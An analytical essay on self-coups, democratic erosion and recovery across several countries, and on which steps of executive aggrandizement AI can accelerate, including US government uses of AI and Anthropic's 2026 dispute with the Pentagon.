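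GIGA reports that planning had begun by March 2024, a month before the election defeat, so the defeat cannot have been the original cause. Yoon had already used prosecutors against opponents and given important posts in the military, police and intelligence services to alumni of his high school. He had also reversed some reforms of the security services. But he had not gained control of the legislature or the Constitutional Court.

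Yoon declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. Special forces secured the election commission's offices but reached the Assembly too late to seal it off. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his rush to the building and called on citizens to defend it. Civilians blocked soldiers, some of whom stalled or refused to carry out orders. About two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 legislators, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after declaring it.

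South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence for offences that included falsifying the martial law proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest. He had also appealed the life sentence he received in February for rebellion (Kim 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

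A third case against Yoon concerns drone flights over North Korea in October 2024. An appeals court reduced his sentence from 30 years to 23 on 4 December 2026, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The court said the flights were meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). A self-coup can therefore surprise the public after months of preparation.

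### The United States: a self-coup, or something else?

Trump lost the November 2020 election, and leaving office would end his presidential protection from federal prosecution. During his term he had removed several inspectors general, and he replaced the defence secretary days after the vote. But the states ran the election, and courts rejected his fraud claims dozens of times.

Over the next two months Trump pressed state officials to change results, asked the Justice Department to support his claims and urged Vice President Mike Pence to discard electoral votes. Georgia's secretary of state refused, senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign, and Pence said he had no such power. On 6 January 2021 Trump told a crowd to march to the Capitol, where Congress was counting the votes. The crowd broke in and stopped the count for several hours. Congress resumed that evening and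 confirmed Joe Biden's victory early the next morning.

Pion-Berlin and colleagues call the January 6 attack an attempted self-coup because a president used coercion to stop another branch from doing its work so that he could keep power. They argue that Trump's role in instigating the attack distinguishes it from an ordinary insurrection. Chin and Wright also count a self-coup attempt, but they base their classification on Trump's pressure on local officials and Pence. In OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), the political scientist Aurel Croissant compares the attack with Yoon's declaration of martial law and argues that both aimed to stop another branch from performing its constitutional duties and holding the government accountable.

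Whether the January 6 attack counts as an attempted coup depends on the definition. Powell and Thyne's list excludes self-coups. Some writers prefer "insurrection" or "riot", since no soldiers took part and the crowd had no means of governing. Trump's defenders point out that he told the crowd to march "peacefully and patriotically". Pion-Berlin and colleagues rely partly on how the rioters understood his words, and they acknowledge that he did not directly order the military to help.

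The label fits the two-month effort better than it fits the riot alone. The lawsuits and recount requests were lawful, but Trump also asked officials to replace a certified result, and the crowd interrupted the final step in confirming that result.

Trump has never stood criminal trial over the effort. The House impeached him, but the Senate vote fell ten short of the two-thirds needed to convict. Federal prosecutors charged him in 2023 and dropped the case after he won the 2024 election, and a Georgia prosecutor ended the state case in November 2025. On his first day back in office, he granted clemency to roughly 1,500 people charged over the attack.

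### How often do self-coups succeed?

Two groups of researchers give very different success rates for democracies.

| Source and type of government | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, presidential democracies | 7 | 2 (29%) |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, parliamentary democracies | 2 | 2 (100%) |
| Pion-Berlin and colleagues, dictatorships | 21 | 18 (86%) |
| Chin and Wright, democratically elected leaders | 46 | More than 80% |

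Pion-Berlin and colleagues' totals imply four successes in nine democracies, although they describe only three, in Pakistan, Peru and Uruguay. By either count, most of these attempts failed, whereas Chin and Wright find that most succeeded.

Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. Pion-Berlin and colleagues look for coercion against a working legislature or court. About 40% of Chin and Wright's cases are attempts to undermine elections or keep the winners from taking office, and only a quarter involve an emergency declaration. Attacks on opposition parties are much more common in their data, and a government can usually jail a rival more easily than it can close a parliament.

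Goldsmith's dataset does not settle the matter, because it also covers non-democracies and stops in 2022, before Yoon's attempt. But it records the target and method of each self-coup, so researchers could use it to test whether attacks on legislatures fail more often than attacks on elections.

Recent events suggest that openly confronting a legislature is risky. If Castillo, Bolsonaro and Yoon are added to the seven presidential cases as failures, and Kais Saied's 2021 self-coup in Tunisia as a success, three of the 11 attempts succeeded (27%). The sample is small, and Tunisia had a mixed system with both a president and a prime minister.

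### Who has to refuse

Pion-Berlin and colleagues conclude that military backing separates successful self-coups from failed ones. Their exception is Nayib Bukele, who had military support in 2020 but failed to force a loan through El Salvador's legislature. South Korea's failed self-coup is a second, partial exception, since significant parts of the deployed units obeyed orders. Military support looks necessary for closing a legislature, but not always sufficient.

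Cause and effect are also hard to separate, because soldiers may abandon a leader who is already failing. In Ecuador in 2005, President Lucio Gutiérrez tried to retire the entire high court. Congress voted to depose him, and the armed forces withdrew their support only when he refused to leave. Civilian resistance can therefore influence soldiers, partly by giving them another lawful authority to obey. Chin and Wright find that both party and military leaders defect in most failed attempts, and Yoon seems to have acted without first winning over his party's leaders.

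Grewal argues that powerful, politicised armies are more likely to stage their own coups but also more willing to refuse a president's orders. Grewal also argues that weak, apolitical armies may obey because they regard refusal as interference in politics. Grewal contrasts Tunisia, where soldiers shut down parliament on Saied's orders, with Guatemala, Indonesia and Brazil, where generals refused to help.

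The American case is not a clear test, because General Mark Milley, the country's top officer, never had to refuse an order to stop Congress from counting the votes. He had publicly signalled before the election that the military should stay out of politics.

### Do seizures complete an erosion or replace one?

A sudden seizure of power might complete a long erosion of democracy, or a leader might resort to one after erosion has failed. We would expect the leader to have already captured most of the institutions that could resist in the first case, and important checks to still be working in the second.

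| Attempt | Earlier erosion | Checks still working | Closer fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, 1992 | Little | Congress and courts | Neither |
| United States, 2020–21 | Some | Courts, states and Congress | Replacement |
| Peru, 2022 | Almost none | Congress, courts and prosecutors | Neither |
| Brazil, 2022–23 | Some | Congress, Supreme Court and electoral authorities | Replacement |
| South Korea, 2024 | Some, especially in the security services | Legislature and Constitutional Court | Mainly replacement |

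Yoon used martial law against a legislature that he had failed to control by other means. GIGA calls it the culmination of a long democratic erosion, and his network of loyalists did make it possible. None of the five cases supports the idea that a seizure merely completes a gradual takeover, though the later ruptures in Venezuela come closer to that pattern.

Castillo, who had no programme of erosion that could fail, acted to avoid removal. So did President Jorge Serrano of Guatemala, who feared impeachment in 1993, and President Abdurrahman Wahid of Indonesia, who already faced it in 2001. Under the decision rule described earlier, a leader with little left to lose may attempt a seizure even when it is unlikely to succeed. Fujimori fits neither explanation because his rupture came early and made his later aggrandizement possible.

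Leaders whose efforts to erode democracy stall do not always try to seize power. *Why Democracies Survive* finds that democracies that backslide have survived more often than they have broken down, and many leaders in this position leave office. Viktor Orbán gave up power after losing the April 2026 election, although he had weakened far more checks than Trump had by 2020.

### The attempts that leave no record

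All these comparisons include only attempts that became visible. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a 2024 analysis of ordinary coups, argues that plotters act mainly when they expect to succeed, which would explain why attempts are rare but often successful. If the same is true of self-coups, the success rate among leaders who tried is higher than it would be for leaders in general. Attempts by desperate leaders such as Castillo lower that rate.

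Plans that leaders abandon are even harder to count. While South Korea's Constitutional Court considered whether to remove President Park Geun-hye in 2017, the defence minister ordered a plan for martial law in case she was reinstated and protests followed. The court removed her, and the plan became public only later. Much of what the public knows about Bolsonaro's draft decree comes from the criminal investigation, which became more urgent after the riot of 8 January. Without the riot, his meetings with the commanders might have stayed secret.

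The threat of a seizure can also succeed without an attempt. If legislators pass a law because they fear soldiers will close the legislature, a dataset may record an ordinary vote. Such cases would make sudden seizures look rarer, and gradual aggrandizement look more lawful, than they are.

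## Is gradual erosion easier to reverse than a coup?

When a seizure of power fails, as in Brazil and South Korea, most institutions survive and can resume functioning. Recovery can take much longer when a leader succeeds, whether by a coup or step by step. Bermeo argued in 2016 that the newer forms of backsliding are easier to reverse than the old ones, because a leader who dismantles democracy piece by piece leaves some of it in place. Opponents can win power back as long as elections remain somewhat competitive, and civic groups can organise as long as they have some freedom.

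Her two examples from late 2015 turned out very differently. Venezuela's opposition had just won a large majority in the legislature, but the government neutralised it within weeks. In Ecuador, Rafael Correa had announced that he would not run again, and a partial recovery followed.

Bermeo also argued that when newer forms of backsliding do end a democracy, the resulting dictatorship tends to be shorter and milder. She looked at the regimes that replaced failed democracies in each decade from the 1950s to the 2000s. The share that stayed undemocratic for at least five years fell markedly, and their average score on the Polity scale moved in a less authoritarian direction. But she wrote that the link between these trends and the form of backsliding "remains an open question".

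That caveat matters because coups changed during the same period. Most coups after the Cold War led to elections within five years, so dictatorships could have become shorter even if gradual erosion was no easier to reverse. Her figures also end in 2009, before democracy broke down in Serbia and Hungary.

### The odds once erosion has begun

Boese, Edgell and colleagues (2021), in *How democracies prevail*, divide democratic survival into two stages. A democracy can avoid serious erosion, or it can start to erode and stop before it breaks down. Most democracies avoid serious erosion. Between 1900 and 2019, a stable democracy had only about a 2% chance of beginning to erode each year, although that chance rose from 1.7% before 1993 to 2.7% afterwards.

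Of the 84 completed episodes, 65 ended in breakdown, and democracy survived in only 19 (23%). The survival rate was almost the same before and after 1993. The chance of breakdown in any year of an episode was about 14%, so opponents often have several years to act.

Other V-Dem figures look quite different. Nord and Lindberg (2025) give one rate for episodes with a known outcome and another for ongoing ones. The 2026 report by Nord and colleagues updates the second rate.

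| Source | Episodes that began in democracies | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Boese and colleagues | 84 finished, 1900 to 2019 | 65 (77%) |
| Nord and Lindberg | 49 with a known outcome, 1994 to 2023 | 40 (82%) |
| Nord and Lindberg | 28 ongoing in 2023 | 13 (46%) |
| Nord and colleagues, 2026 report | 28 ongoing in 2025 | 15 (54%) |

The rates for ongoing episodes are lower mainly because erosion has only just begun in some countries. Of the 13 democracies that had not broken down by the end of 2025, V-Dem had identified eight within the previous two years.

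Suppose four democracies begin to erode every year. Three break down after four years and keep declining for another four, while the fourth recovers after six years without breaking down. The breakdown rate among finished episodes is 75%. But at any given time, 30 countries are in an episode and 12 of them, or 40%, have broken down. Only the 75% rate gives the odds that an eroding democracy will eventually break down.

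The 82% breakdown rate is probably too high, because researchers can record a breakdown as soon as it happens but have to wait until an episode ends to record a survival. Nord and Lindberg's totals imply that their 49 known outcomes include 13 breakdowns in ongoing episodes. Without those, the rate is 27 of 36, or 75%. Their data cover 64 episodes since 1994, of which 15 were still undecided in 2023. The final rate will therefore fall between 63%, if all 15 democracies survive, and 86%, if none do. About three in four is a reasonable estimate.

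### How often countries recover

Breakdown and recovery rates can both be high, because a country can lose its democracy and regain it. In *When Autocratization is Reversed*, Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024) counted the cases since 1900 in which a substantial improvement in democracy began within five years of the end of a substantial decline. They found 98 of these turnarounds, or 48% of all 204 finished episodes of decline. Since the mid-1990s, the share is 70% (32 of 46).

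The 70% figure is less encouraging than it sounds. It includes countries that were never democratic and returned to an earlier, milder form of autocracy. It also leaves out 40 episodes still under way in 2022. If none of those episodes ended in recovery, the share would drop to about 37%. Gradual declines are especially likely to be left out because they take longer to finish.

Of the study's 44 turnarounds that started in democracies, 39 passed through a breakdown first. This shows that countries can recover from a breakdown, but we can't use these cases to estimate how often they do, because the 44 include only countries that recovered. Nord and Lindberg report that 54% of breakdowns since 1994 were later reversed.

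The turnaround study also suggests a reason to doubt Bermeo's argument. When soldiers briefly close a parliament or court, its members and staff can return and resume their work. A leader who takes over those institutions gradually may turn them into tools of the government, and civic groups may lose the ability to organise. The study did not test this idea, but its seven incomplete recoveries are consistent with it, since those countries had declined for 5.6 years on average, compared with 2.9 years for all turnarounds. Seven cases are weak evidence, however, and one of them is The Gambia, where the decline began with a coup.

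None of these studies compares coups with gradual takeovers in similar countries and follows both groups for the same length of time, as a fair test would.

### Recovery before and after a breakdown

The 2026 report lists ten countries that at the end of 2025 were recovering from an earlier decline. Benin and Thailand had improved but were still autocracies. The table shows how much each of the other eight had gained on the Liberal Democracy Index.

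| Country | Main turning point | Gain | Had democracy broken down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | Opposition victory, 2023 | 0.23 | No |
| Guatemala | Opposition victory, 2023 | 0.19 | No |
| Brazil | President's defeat, 2022 | 0.16 | No |
| Lesotho | Reforms, 2018–19 | 0.14 | No |
| Botswana | Governing party's defeat, 2024 | 0.08 | No |
| Mauritius | Change of government, 2024 | 0.29 | Yes |
| Bolivia | New election, 2020 | 0.14 | Yes |
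| Zambia | President's defeat, 2021 | 0.07 | Yes |

The average gain was about the same in both groups, at 0.16 without a breakdown and 0.17 after one. Crossing V-Dem's line between democracy and autocracy did not obviously make recovery harder, although three countries are too few to be sure. In six of the eight countries, recovery began when the governing side lost an election. This supports Bermeo's point that elections that survive the erosion give opponents a way back.

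### Poland: a new government facing old appointees

Winning an election does not give a new government control of the courts. After Law and Justice came to power in Poland in 2015, it refused to recognise judges the outgoing parliament had appointed to the Constitutional Tribunal, which can strike down laws. It appointed loyalists instead and in 2016 made a sympathetic judge, Julia Przyłębska, the Tribunal's president. It also gave a minister the power to hire and fire the heads of public broadcasters, and dozens of journalists and managers soon lost their jobs.

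Donald Tusk's coalition won the 2023 election and tried to reverse these changes. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) describes how the Tribunal obstructed the coalition's efforts to make the public media independent. Parliament then passed two bills to overhaul the Tribunal. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, tried to stop them with his veto and the Tribunal's help.

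The coalition lacked the three-fifths majority it needed to override a veto. Its best hope was the presidential election of June 2025, but Karol Nawrocki won with the support of Law and Justice. At the end of that year, Poland's democracy score was still below its 2015 level.

Bianchi and colleagues point out that a government in this position has two bad options. If it follows the rules, the previous government's appointees can block it for years. If it breaks them, it weakens respect for the law and gives the next government an excuse to do the same. Critics accused Tusk's government of breaking the rules in December 2023, when it used company law to replace the managers of public broadcasters. Even some opponents of Law and Justice questioned whether that was legal.

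### Zambia: a recovery that relapsed

Zambia had been an electoral autocracy since 2013, and President Edgar Lungu's government had jailed the opposition leader, Hakainde Hichilema, on a treason charge. Hichilema won the 2021 election after civic groups mobilised to keep the vote credible. His government decriminalised criticism of the president, and by 2022 V-Dem classified Zambia as a democracy again.

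The reforms then stalled while the economy kept struggling. According to Bianchi and colleagues, the government became intolerant of critics, prevented opposition parties from organising and introduced a cybercrime law so intrusive that the American embassy warned US citizens about it. V-Dem moved Zambia back to electoral autocracy in 2025, though within the margin of error. That score predates the general election due in August 2026.

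Bianchi and colleagues see Zambia as an example of a common problem. Coalitions that defeat an autocratic leader inherit an office with few limits on its powers, and they often include politicians who mainly want power for themselves. Even a leader who sincerely promised reform has reasons to keep those powers when the government becomes unpopular.

### Do recoveries last?

Bianchi and colleagues argue that V-Dem's researchers have overstated how resilient democracies are. They considered only turnarounds that ended in democracy and checked whether each country kept its new score for five years, allowing a drop of up to 0.05 on the Electoral Democracy Index. About 82% of recoveries before 1994 passed this test. Only two have passed it since, in Mali and Malawi, and neither country was democratic in the sixth year.

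The contrast is striking, but the test is strict. A country that slips from 0.70 to 0.64 fails it, even though it is still clearly a democracy and the drop is too small for V-Dem to record a new episode of autocratization. In addition, five of the 21 recent recoveries ended in 2022, too late for a five-year test. Leaving them out gives two lasting recoveries in 16, or 13%. Few recent recoveries have kept all their gains, but this does not mean that nearly all of them collapsed.

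Lasting recoveries became less common as executive aggrandizement spread, which could mean that gradual erosion does deeper damage. But like Bermeo's evidence on successor regimes, this compares two periods between which many other things changed. Bianchi and colleagues attribute part of the decline to weaker international support for democracy.

They also warn that failed recoveries could lead to an "authoritarian spiral", in which each new government disappoints voters and its autocratic predecessors return. Sri Lanka seemed to follow this path. Maithripala Sirisena defeated President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015 and promised to limit presidential power, but Rajapaksa's loyalists still filled many institutions. In 2018 Sirisena tried to make Rajapaksa prime minister, and a year later Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya won the presidency.

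But mass protests drove Sri Lanka's president, Gotabaya Rajapaksa, from office in 2022, and voters chose a president from outside the traditional parties in 2024. By the end of 2025, the country had the highest democracy score in its history.

### Hungary's 2026 election and the role of leaders' mistakes

Hungary is the most important recent test because Viktor Orbán had 16 years to secure his position before voters removed him in April 2026. His defeat alone did not show how well Hungarian democracy would recover.

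Orbán's party, Fidesz, had used its two-thirds majority to elect Constitutional Court judges to twelve-year terms and to pass many laws that only another two-thirds majority can change. Owners friendly to the party controlled much of the private media. An election defeat does not by itself undo any of this. V-Dem has not yet published scores for 2026, and it will take until at least 2031 to see whether any recovery lasts five years.

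Before Orbán's defeat, Williamson and colleagues had cited him as a leader who avoided the mistakes that allowed democracy to survive under other leaders. They compared five democracies that survived aggrandizement with four similar cases that broke down. South Korea and Hungary started with similar scores on the Electoral Democracy Index, 0.84 and 0.86. South Korea's democracy began to decline under President Lee Myung-bak in 2008 but later recovered, while Hungary's broke down.

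Leaders in both groups used similar methods against the media, civic groups and the courts. In all five democracies that survived, economic mismanagement or corruption led to protests, and the leaders responded badly because they overestimated their popularity and underestimated the institutions that could still stop them. They lost office through elections or impeachment. The leaders who ended democracy were better at shifting blame, often by turning voters against a supposed common enemy.

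If this is right, survival depends partly on luck. But mistakes are easier to identify once a leader has fallen. Erdoğan also faced mass protests and corruption allegations in 2013, and if he had lost power, his response might now look like a fatal error. Hungary's election also complicates the explanation, because a leader can avoid such mistakes long enough to end democracy and still lose power later.

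### Which steps are hardest to undo

V-Dem's data on the 18 countries that were democratizing in 2025 give some idea of which institutions improve most readily.

| What improved | Number of countries |
|---|---|
| Impartial public administration; academic and cultural freedom | 12 |
| Less government censorship; less repression of civic groups | 11 |
| Less harassment of journalists | 10 |
| Fairer elections; more independent election authorities | 9 |
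| More independent high courts; greater respect by the executive for the constitution | 8 |

A new government can stop censoring newspapers on its first day, but it usually can't replace judges until their terms end. The table fits that explanation only loosely, because public administration also depends on personnel and is at the top of the table. The counts also don't show how many of the 18 countries had initially suffered damage in each area, and eight were not recovering from a recent decline.

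There is better evidence that courts matter while a democracy is eroding. Boese and colleagues found that strong judicial checks on the executive were associated with a lower risk of breakdown after erosion had begun, while legislative checks were not. They do not claim that the courts caused the difference. If the courts did cause it, a leader who captured them would deprive opponents of protection now and make the damage harder for a future government to repair.

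After a coup, soldiers can reopen parliament quickly if they choose to, but voters may have no chance to remove them. Among the ongoing breakdowns discussed earlier, the three Sahel countries where soldiers took power have not held a presidential election since. The ten countries where elected leaders presided over the breakdown kept multiparty elections, and Hungarian voters used one to remove Orbán.

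The Sahel juntas may be unusually reluctant to give up power, given how many earlier coups led to elections within five years. Still, the comparison suggests Bermeo was partly right. Opponents tend to have a better chance of removing the ruler under gradual erosion than after a coup, but they may then find it harder to repair the institutions.

### Is a rupture the point of no return?

Countries can recover from a rupture. Of all turnarounds since 1900, 68% passed through a closed autocracy, which holds no multiparty elections for the executive. Many of those countries had suffered coups or foreign occupation. These cases again include only countries that recovered, so they do not show how likely recovery is.

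Democracy can also become very hard to restore without a single decisive act. V-Dem considers Turkey's episode of autocratization finished because the country has settled into a stable autocracy. Turkey's clearest candidate for a rupture, the 2025 arrest of Erdoğan's main challenger, came long after its democracy had broken down.

A more useful test is whether the government would leave office if it lost an election. Neither its opponents nor outside observers can be sure until it loses one. Orbán left in 2026, but in Venezuela Nicolás Maduro stayed after the 2024 election, and that rupture showed how much control his government had already gained.

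Other ruptures change what is possible later, as the dismissal of El Salvador's constitutional judges did in 2021. But unless Nayib Bukele loses an election, nobody will know whether the dismissal was enough to keep him in power against the voters' wishes.

Even then, "no return" usually means no return for a long time. The turnaround study does not count Argentina's recovery from its last military dictatorship because the improvement began six years after the decline ended, one year more than the study allows. Yahya Jammeh ruled The Gambia for 22 years after his 1994 coup. He lost an election in December 2016, refused to accept the result and left only after neighbouring countries sent in troops. By the end of 2025 The Gambia was a democracy again, and its score had risen by 0.41, the largest gain of any country then democratizing.

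## Which steps of aggrandizement AI can speed up, and which it cannot

An eroding democracy often takes several years to break down, partly because aggrandizement requires a lot of work and waiting. Staff have to draft laws, review officials and search through critics' records. The leader then has to wait for elections, court rulings and the end of judges' terms. AI can speed up much of the staff's work, but it can't bring forward an election.

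The table separates the two for five common tasks. Most of the evidence comes from the United States.

| Task | What AI can speed up | What still takes time or consent | Government use in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting laws and decrees | Searching old rules and writing new ones | Legislative votes, public comment, court review | Documented for choosing rules to repeal |
| Screening and replacing officials | Reading files, contracts and messages | Job protections, finding willing successors | Documented for contracts, disputed for loyalty |
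| Finding grounds to investigate critics | Searching records for possible offences | Prosecutors, grand juries and judges | Little public evidence outside immigration |
| Monitoring speech | Reading millions of posts | Legal power to punish the speaker | Announced for visa holders |
| Producing propaganda | Making text, images and video | Outlets, and an audience that believes them | Documented, with unknown effects |

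### Drafting laws and decrees

Drafting legal changes has rarely held a leader back. József Szájer, a politician in Viktor Orbán's party, said he wrote Hungary's 2011 constitution on his iPad. The party could adopt the constitution because it held two-thirds of the seats in parliament. Without those seats, drafting it faster would not have helped.

AI helps more when a government wants to change thousands of rules at once. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting unit, built an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations. A presentation dated 1 July suggested eliminating about 100,000 of them because the law no longer required them, according to Fox Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations*. The process would be mostly automated, with some feedback from staff. Staff had already used the tool for decisions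 on 1,083 sections of regulations, according to the excerpt in The Jackpot's *DOGE Builds AI Tool to Cut 50 Percent of Federal Regulations*.

After choosing a rule to repeal, American agencies usually still have to publish a proposal, consider public comments and give reasons that will survive a lawsuit. AI can summarise the comments and draft the reasons, but the public still needs time to reply and judges need time to rule. Repealing a regulation also doesn't necessarily weaken a check on the president, so the tool is better evidence of how much clerical work AI can do than of aggrandizement.

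Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) predicts that AI much more capable than today's could help leaders find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. This is conjecture, since there is no public evidence of a government doing it. Hugo Chávez found such a weakness in Venezuela's constitution without AI, and he still needed the Supreme Court's consent to exploit it.

### Screening and replacing officials

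A government that wants to purge staff or cut spending first has to decide what to cut. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, a DOGE engineer wrote a program that used a language model to identify contracts the department could do without. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that the program had flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It processed only about the first 2,500 words of each, and it valued some small contracts at $34 million.

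The evidence on staffing is weaker. In February 2025 the government asked federal employees to email five things they had done the previous week. NBC News reported that officials would use a language model to assess the replies, but Elon Musk, who was leading the cuts, said no model was needed. Reuters reported in April that managers at the Environmental Protection Agency had heard that Musk's team was using AI to look for messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency denied using AI to make personnel decisions.

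The largest staff cuts did not depend on AI. The government emailed most federal employees an offer of several months' pay if they resigned, and about 150,000 accepted. Trump also dismissed inspectors general by email in a single evening. Where officials have legal protection, AI can draw up a list of whom to dismiss faster, but the government still has to defend the dismissals in court and find people willing to take the jobs. AI that could do the jobs itself would remove the need to find willing replacements, a limit that matters most in an open seizure of power.

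### Searching for offences and monitoring speech

The best-documented case of speech monitoring concerns foreigners living in the United States. *State Dept. to use AI to revoke visas of foreign students* (Axios, March 2025) describes "Catch and Revoke", a programme in which officials planned to use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas or other designated terrorist groups. One official said it would be negligent to ignore publicly available information. Abed Ayoub, head of the American-Arab Anti-Discrimination Committee, objected that the government was policing speech with faulty technology.

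A trial that July showed that people still did much of the related work by hand. According to the court's findings in *Deportation Ruling* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security told its intelligence office to review about 5,000 people named on a private website about alleged hatred of Israel, Jews and the United States. The usual unit could not handle the work, so the office moved analysts from terrorism, counterintelligence, cybercrime and trade. They wrote reports on fewer than 5% of the names, at most about 250 people.

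The official in charge testified that a small number of analysts might have needed six months to get through 5,000 names. At that rate, they would need 5,500 years to review the more than 55 million visas that the government reportedly planned to check, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS plans to review more than 55 million visas for violations*. The comparison is rough, because checking a visa record is much simpler than investigating a protester. But it shows why automated reading could matter more for surveillance than for lawmaking. Most people used to escape scrutiny because the government had too few people to read their records, and AI removes much of that protection.

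The government moved quickly even with human analysts. Trump issued an executive order on antisemitism in late January 2025. On 6 March, analysts completed a report on Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead protests at Columbia University. The report listed no criminal history. Officials referred Khalil to the State Department the next day, and immigration officers arrested him on 8 March.

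The courts took much longer. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which represented the academic associations that sued, records that the judge ruled against the deportation policy on 30 September 2025 and issued a remedy on 22 January 2026, more than ten months after Khalil's arrest. Another visa policy, aimed at people who had worked in fields such as fact-checking and content moderation, lasted from May 2025 until a judge paused it in July 2026 (*Judge halts visa denials tied to social media work* (2026)).

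It is less clear how far this monitoring extends beyond visa holders. In a complaint published by EFF (2026), unions allege that the government uses AI to search for disfavoured opinions among foreigners living legally in the country, including permanent residents. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that Homeland Security's 2025 inventory lists 35 law-enforcement uses of AI that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The department's law-enforcement uses include analysing social media and sorting tips from the public. An April letter from Rep. Goldman's office (2026) raised concerns that such tools were being used on citizens, journalists and protesters, although two senior officials had told Congress that the department was not maintaining a database.

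The government can't deport citizens. It needs a criminal case to imprison one, and a grand jury must approve any serious federal charge. In November 2025 a judge threw out a mortgage fraud indictment against Letitia James, the New York attorney general who had won a civil fraud case against Trump. In December two grand juries declined to approve a new one. AI could search every official's mortgage records for inconsistencies, but it could not have given prosecutors the grand jury votes they lacked. An investigation can still frighten and exhaust a critic without leading to charges, and AI could make such investigations much easier to start.

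### Producing propaganda

AI has made propaganda very cheap to produce. In October 2025 Trump posted an AI-generated video of himself dropping sludge on protesters from a fighter jet. There is no good evidence that such material has helped any government weaken a court or legislature, so claims that it will are largely conjecture.

A leader who wants to control what people hear also needs control over the media that reach them. Orbán relied on friendly owners of hundreds of media outlets. Nord and colleagues find that 30 of the countries autocratizing in 2025 stepped up repression of civil society, and slightly more of them increased media censorship. These governments evidently did not see more propaganda as a substitute for silencing critics.

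### Can a supplier refuse? Anthropic and the Pentagon

Governments buy much of their AI from companies. Tech Policy Press' *Five findings from an analysis* examined an inventory of Homeland Security's AI and found very few products that the department had built itself. A company might therefore check the executive by refusing to allow certain uses, much as an official does by refusing an order.

In 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. The Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude "for any lawful purpose", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

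The word "lawful" mattered because the law allows a good deal of surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may be harmless alone, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He objected to autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current AI too unreliable. The dispute shows that the Pentagon would not accept a supplier's restrictions, not that it planned either use.

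On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and it refused on 26 February (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label it a supply-chain risk. Neither directive cited any legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine's *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (2026)). In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

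The courts reached opposite results. On 27 August a federal judge in California permanently barred the administration from enforcing its measures against Anthropic. The judge found that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority accepted that Claude posed a risk because its built-in restrictions had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. The Pentagon was also unsure that Claude would work when needed, after a dispute over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in the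 majority's view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the law covers suppliers who might sabotage a product or steal data, and that its history concerns hostile states, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). She did not think it applied to a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. The rulings concern different laws, so both can stand, but they differ on why the government acted.

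On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The full court had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

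Constantin reports that by September, without waiting for the outcome, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. In June, a presidential memo had also barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the military depends on unless the government approved.

So far, a supplier can keep its product out of certain uses, but it may lose the government's business and cannot stop a competitor from replacing it. Suppliers therefore face the same coordination problem as officials who receive an illegal order. More than 100 Google employees asked their company to adopt similar limits, according to Fortune.

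Supplier refusals are also an imperfect democratic check, because unelected executives could block policies that voters support. Amodei accepts that military decisions belong to the government. A law against mass surveillance would bind every supplier and the government itself, but a leader who controls the legislature can keep it from passing.

### A time budget for aggrandizement

Faster clerical work has a limited effect, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a leader needs 48 months to remove the main checks on the executive. Clerical work takes 20 of those months, and the other 28 are spent waiting for elections, court rulings and the end of officials' terms.

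If AI makes the clerical work ten times faster, that work takes two months instead of 20, and the total falls by 38%, to 30 months. Even if the clerical work took no time at all, the leader would still need 28 months. Speeding up one part of a process cannot save more time than that part originally took, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law.

Even without AI, a president can shorten the wait by ruling by decree. An executive order does not need a majority in the legislature, and it usually takes effect before any court has ruled on it. Suppose this cuts the wait from 28 months to ten.

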